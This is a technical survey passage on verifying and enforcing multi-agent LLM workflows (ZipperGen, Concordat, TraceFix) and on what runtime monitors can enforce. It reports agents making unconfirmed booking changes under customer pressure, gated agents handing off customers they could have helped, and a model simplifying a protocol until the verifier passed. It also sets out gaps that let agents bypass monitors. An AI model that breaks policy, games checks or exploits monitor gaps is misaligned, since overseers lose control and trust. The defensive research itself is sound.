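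Orchestrator needs the control message because messages from different senders can arrive in any order. Executor may finish before Reviewer has opened the plan. Without a control message, an Orchestrator that has a result but no critique can't tell whether a critique is still coming. It would either wait forever whenever Planner skipped the review, or go ahead and sometimes ignore a critique.

In CSP terms, Planner makes an internal choice, and the others make an external choice that Planner's message settles. This prevents any participant from committing to the wrong branch, the fault behind seven of the TraceFix repairs, but it adds traffic. In a loop, the owner announces every round and then the exit, so ten rounds among five participants can add 44 control messages.

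The example also shows that the developer is still responsible for getting the workflow right. Planner sends the plan to Executor without waiting for the critique, so the review can change the final summary but not what Executor does. If the team meant the review as permission to proceed, the workflow is wrong, and ZipperGen will still project it as written. The developer has to change the workflow so that Planner sends the plan to Executor only after Reviewer has answered. Projection then preserves this order in the running system.

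### What Lean has checked

Bollig, Függer and Nowak proved two facts about projection and checked the proofs in the Lean proof assistant. First, the separate programs can produce every run of the global workflow, with control messages added. Second, deleting the control messages from any complete run of the separate programs gives a run of the global workflow.

The proof uses a lemma that any partial run of the separate programs can be extended to a complete run, so the programs cannot deadlock. The difficult case is one part of a workflow followed by another, because participants move from the first part to the second at different times. Executor may be well into the second part while Reviewer is still in the first. The lemma shows that the participants who are behind can always finish the first part in a way that fits what the others have already done.

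Deriving each participant's program from the workflow avoids the state explosion that limits model checkers, because it requires no state search. The combined size of the programs grows only in proportion to the number of participants times the size of the workflow.

The theorem covers only runs in which every loop ends and every action returns. If Executor's language model never responds, Orchestrator waits forever. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which establishes only that the run could still be completed. Bollig and his co-authors leave time limits for such calls to future work. The proofs also cover only the language and its projection rules, but not the Python program that implements them.

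For A and B, the more serious limit is that the language has messages, actions, choices and loops, but no locks. If A takes R and D inside an action, the theorem treats that action as one step that always finishes, so it does not cover a deadlock between A's action and B's. The developer would have to express access to the tools as messages, for example by having A tell B when it has finished. That requires one workflow covering both agents, which nobody can write if the agents belong to separate applications that share a server.

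A language model can also write the workflow while the system runs. The software rejects any workflow with a syntax or type error and projects the rest, so the coordination of an accepted workflow has the same guarantee as one written by hand. In a small test, Bollig and his co-authors asked six language models, none newer than GPT-4.1, to spread an arithmetic calculation over three workers, with ten runs each:

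| Model | Accepted at the first attempt | Accepted within eight attempts | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini and two Qwen models | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 28 accepted workflows ran to the end, but six gave the wrong answer because they applied a rule about division by zero to only part of the expression. GPT-4.1 wrote valid workflows most reliably but still made four of the six mistakes, so a valid protocol is weak evidence that the work is right.

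### Decisions based on old news

The agent that owns a decision may not know what has happened elsewhere. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* extends ZipperGen with conditions on what that agent has learned so far. In its example, a TestRunner and a Security agent examine a patch, and a Committer decides whether to merge it. The Committer may merge only if the latest result it knows of from each of the other two agents is a pass for the version it is about to merge.

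To evaluate such a condition, each participant records how many events it knows of at every other participant, and the relevant values at the latest one. It attaches this record to its messages, and the receiver uses the counts to keep the newer information, even when an old report arrives late. A proof checked in Lean shows that the answer each participant computes this way agrees with the definition of the condition.

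The answer can still be out of date. Suppose the TestRunner reports that a patch passes, then finds a failure and sends a second message, which is still in transit when the Committer decides. The Committer correctly follows the rules and merges the patch. An observer with a complete log would have stopped the merge, but no participant has that log.

This is acceptable for a merge that someone can reverse. If the late message is a person's withdrawal of approval and the decision is B's deployment, the same sequence of events breaks permission safety. A gate therefore still has to check the approval when the deployment takes effect. ZipperGen also records approvals and replays them after a restart without asking again, so a team that lets people withdraw approval has to include the withdrawal in the workflow.

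### Session types

Projection comes from older work on multiparty session types. In the classical form, as *CoMPSeT* (2025) describes it, a global type specifies which messages the participants exchange and how the session unfolds. Projection turns the global type into a local type for each participant, and a type checker compares each participant's program with its local type before any of the programs run.

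Standard projection doesn't work for every global type. A participant not involved in a choice has to behave consistently in both branches, because it isn't told which branch was taken. In the review workflow, Orchestrator waits for a critique in one branch but not the other, so a standard projection would normally reject the workflow until the developer added a message. ZipperGen adds the message itself, so its projection is always defined. This matters most when a language model writes the workflow, since the model can't be relied on to make behavior consistent across branches.

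Type checking also requires a program to check, but a language model's decisions are not written as a program. ZipperGen avoids this problem by keeping the model out of the coordination. The alternative is to let the model choose its own steps and enforce the type at runtime.

### Offering only the tools that are legal now

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, takes this second approach for a single agent. Concordat is a Python library in which an agent is a class and its tools are methods. The developer marks each method with the state in which it is legal and the state or states it can lead to. An agent that issues refunds could have this protocol:

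| State | Legal step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| `start` | `verify_identity` | `verified` or `denied` |
| `verified` | `propose_refund` | `awaiting_approval` |
| `awaiting_approval` | `approve_refund`, which only a person can decide | `refunded` or `denied` |

On each turn, the library gives the language model only the tools that are legal in the current state, so at `start` it leaves out `propose_refund`. If the model calls that tool anyway, the library returns an error before the tool's code runs. The library also turns off parallel calls, so that the model can take each call into account before making the next.

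When the developer defines the class, the library checks that every state is reachable and has a route to a final one. This rules out dead ends in the protocol, but the model can still stop partway.

Sikaroudi tested this on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. Concordat's protocol for the task had two states, and the tools that change bookings were available in only one of them. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" led to that state, and any other customer message led to the other. The standard agent had the same policy in its prompt but always had access to all the tools.

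With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi then instructed the simulated customers to refuse the first request for confirmation with something like "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again:

| Language model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
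| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The zeros are unsurprising, because the library and the measurement use the same test for a "yes". The informative result is how often the standard agent made changes without confirmation. τ-bench mostly failed to detect this. In the first set of Haiku runs, it gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the final booking matched the expected one.

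Neither difference in tasks passed is statistically significant. But 13 of the Haiku runs succeeded only with the standard agent, and in 11 of these the Concordat agent had given up and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added instructions to keep asking for a clear yes. With gpt-4.1, the Concordat agent transferred fewer customers than the standard one (7 against 11), but this can't be attributed to the instructions because the model changed at the same time.

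The two-state protocol is looser than the approval rule for B. It would accept "yes, but not that one". Since only a customer message changes the state, the agent can make several changes after a single yes, including changes it never described. A specification like the earlier one, with one deployment per approval and the version named in the event, would catch both faults. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use.

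### Subclasses that skip a step

A company might write one compliant refund agent and let other teams extend it. In Python, a subclass could add a tool `instant_refund` that leads directly from `start` to `refunded`. When a developer defines a subclass, Concordat checks it against its parent.

The basic requirement is trace refinement with hiding, which means that deleting the subclass's new steps from any of its runs must leave a run of the parent. This does not catch the shortcut, because deleting `instant_refund` from ⟨instant_refund⟩ leaves the empty trace, which every process has. The library therefore also compares states. Like the checker for permission rules, it explores pairs. Each pair consists of a state of the subclass and the set of parent states that the run could correspond to. The search starts at (`start`, {`start`}). A new step leaves the set unchanged, so after `instant_refund`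 the pair is (`refunded`, {`start`}). The library rejects the subclass because `refunded` is a parent state that is not in the set.

The check can still miss a bypass. If the new tool pays the refund inside its own code and leads from `start` back to `start`, the pair is still (`start`, {`start`}), and the subclass is safe by Sikaroudi's definition. The check compares the names of steps and states, not what a method does. A team that relies on it should keep the payment credential out of the subclass's reach, as the gate does with the deployment key.

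The library also has to be correct. An early version accepted negative budgets, so an agent could increase its own token allowance by handing work to another agent.

### Checking the protocol, then watching the agents

A Concordat protocol covers one agent, so two Concordat agents could still deadlock over R and D. TraceFix covers several agents at once. Claude Opus 4.6 first lists the agents, the locks, and the channels, with the kinds of message each channel may carry. It then writes the PlusCal steps that TLC checks. Repairs change the steps but not the list.

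All 48 protocols passed within four repairs, 30 of them (62.5%) at the first attempt. The first-attempt rate fell from 14 of 16 easy tasks to 12 of 16 medium ones and 4 of 16 hard ones. TLC never took more than a minute per task. Writing and repairing a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average.

Xia and colleagues then ran the tasks in four ways:

- With the monitor, each agent had its verified steps in its prompt and chose its own actions. The software rejected any operation on an undeclared channel or lock, or with an undeclared kind of message.
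- With prompts only, the agents had the same tools and the same kind of prompt, but the software checked only that a tool existed.
- With a mediator, the software performed all lock and channel operations for the agents, so they could not depart from the protocol.
- With chat only, the agents shared a chat room and had no locks, channels or protocol.

They used two language models and up to two injected faults per run, such as a failing tool, for 3,456 runs in all. These are the results for gpt-5-mini, the stronger of the two:

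| Runtime | Deadlock or livelock | All objectives met | Average share of objectives met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 8.8% | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| Prompts only | 21.1% | 69.7% | 86.2% |
| Mediator | 4.5% | 44.7% | 78.4% |
| Chat only | 32.6% | 29.3% | 75.0% |

The first two rows differ only in what the software checks, so most of the drop from 21.1% to 8.8% is probably due to the monitor. With gpt-5-nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points with the monitor or the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points with prompts or chat only. The smaller loss is due to enforcing the verified protocol. Xia and colleagues attribute it to the protocol itself, but the agents with prompts only had that protocol too.

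In a separate test of the value of verification, Xia and colleagues ran 15 tasks with both the verified protocol and a version that had failed the check, using the monitor in every run. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1% of runs with the failed version (42 of 135) and 14.1% with the verified one (19 of 135). The difference was largest when they injected faults.

In one of these tasks, TLC found that the protocol could deadlock in the same way as A and B, with a developer agent holding the repository while it waited for the build server and a test agent doing the reverse. None of the nine runs of that protocol deadlocked, so the runs alone would not have revealed the problem. Its agents met every objective when nothing went wrong. With two injected faults, they met only 70.8% on average, while agents using the verified version met them all.

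A single agent doing the same work in sequence cost about $0.10 per run, compared with $0.19 for the monitored team, and it had no other agents to deadlock with. But it took about 304 seconds, versus 93 for the team.

### Why verified protocols still deadlocked

TLC verified the order of each agent's steps, but the monitor doesn't check that order. Suppose the verified protocol has both A and B take R before D. If B's language model requests D first, the monitor allows it because D is a declared lock that B may use. A then takes R, and the two agents deadlock.

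The monitor guarantees only that the trace of operations belongs to *E**, where *E* is the set of declared operations. This is also true of an unrestricted agent's trace, so properties that hold for unrestricted agents still hold, including mutual exclusion, which the locks enforce. Runs with the monitor had no lock violations, compared with 879 with chat only. The proof of deadlock freedom no longer applies, because it covers only agents that follow their steps.

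Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% to steps in the wrong order. That may not be the whole explanation, because the figure includes livelocks, which TLC was not configured to detect. They suggest adding a counter that records each agent's position in its steps, so the monitor could reject a step that comes too early. Nobody has tested this yet, and it would make the monitor more like the mediator.

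### Why the strictest runtime finished less

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but met all the objectives in only 44.7% of runs. When a tool failed in a way the protocol did not cover, the mediator had no next step, while an agent under the monitor could retry the tool or do something else first. The mediated runs still met 78.4% of their objectives on average, so they usually stalled after meeting most of them.

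The same thing happened to Concordat's agent when it transferred customers it could have helped. In both cases, the restriction worked, and the loss came from what happened after a refusal. Developers can reduce this loss by including tool failures in the protocol, but each new branch makes the model larger, and they can't foresee every failure. With the weaker gpt-5-nano, the mediator overtook prompts alone on the average share of objectives met, so strictness helps more when the agents are less capable.

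### Repairs that remove the problem from the model

Five of the 29 repairs were responses to TLC running out of time rather than to a counterexample. In these cases, the language model simplified the protocol until the search finished, either by allowing fewer messages in a queue or by making the agents' retry behavior simpler. The simulated tasks still included the retries.

The earlier coordinator that finishes after two reports shows the danger. It deadlocks because a worker whose tool call fails reports a second time. If we remove the retry from the worker, the model becomes

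```
Work(w) = report.w -> ack.w -> SKIP
```

and the check passes, with the faulty coordinator unchanged. The running worker still retries, so the deadlock is still there.

A sound abstraction may add behaviour to a model but never remove any. This repair is unsound because it removes the behaviour that causes the fault, an effect Xia and colleagues call semantic drift. In the paired test, verification clearly helped tasks whose failed version had deadlocked, but one task whose failed version had timed out showed no benefit and another showed only a moderate one.

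One hard task also timed out in a later test, even with the default limits of three messages per queue and five minutes for the search. It therefore probably passed in the main results because of a smaller queue limit or a simplified protocol. A team using such a tool should find out which repairs followed a timeout and have a person compare the model before and after each one.

### What a monitor can enforce at all

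The three systems leave different faults open:

| Fault | ZipperGen | Concordat | TraceFix with its monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent takes its steps in the wrong order | Prevented, except inside an action | Prevented for one agent's tools | Possible |
| Two agents wait for each other's locks | Outside the language | Not covered | Excluded in the model, possible in a run |
| An agent stops while others depend on it | Possible | Possible | Possible |
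| A permitted step does harm | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A monitor can't do much about an agent that stops. Fred Schneider considered monitors that watch a system, have no information about what the system might do next, and can only halt it. According to *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), he found that they can enforce exactly the safety properties.

A monitor should never let a forbidden run through and never interfere with a permitted one, requirements that *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) calls soundness and transparency. A monitor that can only halt agents cannot meet both for the liveness property that B eventually carries out every approved deployment. As long as B could still deploy, halting it might interrupt a permitted run, so the monitor must wait at every step. It therefore lets through the forbidden run in which B never deploys.

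More powerful monitors, called edit automata, can also hold back actions or insert new ones. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) notes that they can enforce some liveness properties. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that a gate for irreversible tool calls doesn't have this power. For example, to enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, an edit automaton can hold the payment back until the confirmation comes and then release both. A gate has to decide about the payment at once. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run that might have followed the rule. Holding the payment back would also be awkward with a language model, because the model normally waits for the result of one call before it makes the next.

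Ray proves that a gate can enforce exactly those safety policies that its memory can track, such as a daily spending limit or a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access. This assumes that the gate can tell which calls are forbidden. If it relies on a classifier to recognise personal data, for instance, the classifier's errors get through. Ray also shows that blocking calls changes the agent's later calls, so measurements from runs without the gate may not predict how well it will work. The transferred airline customers are an example.

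A monitor can still help with deadlock if the team expresses part of the problem as a safety property. For example, "No agent asks for R while it holds D" is a safety property because a single trace can refute it, and it rules out a circular wait between A and B. Recovering R from an agent that has stopped still requires a lock with a time limit, which goes beyond what Schneider's monitor may do.
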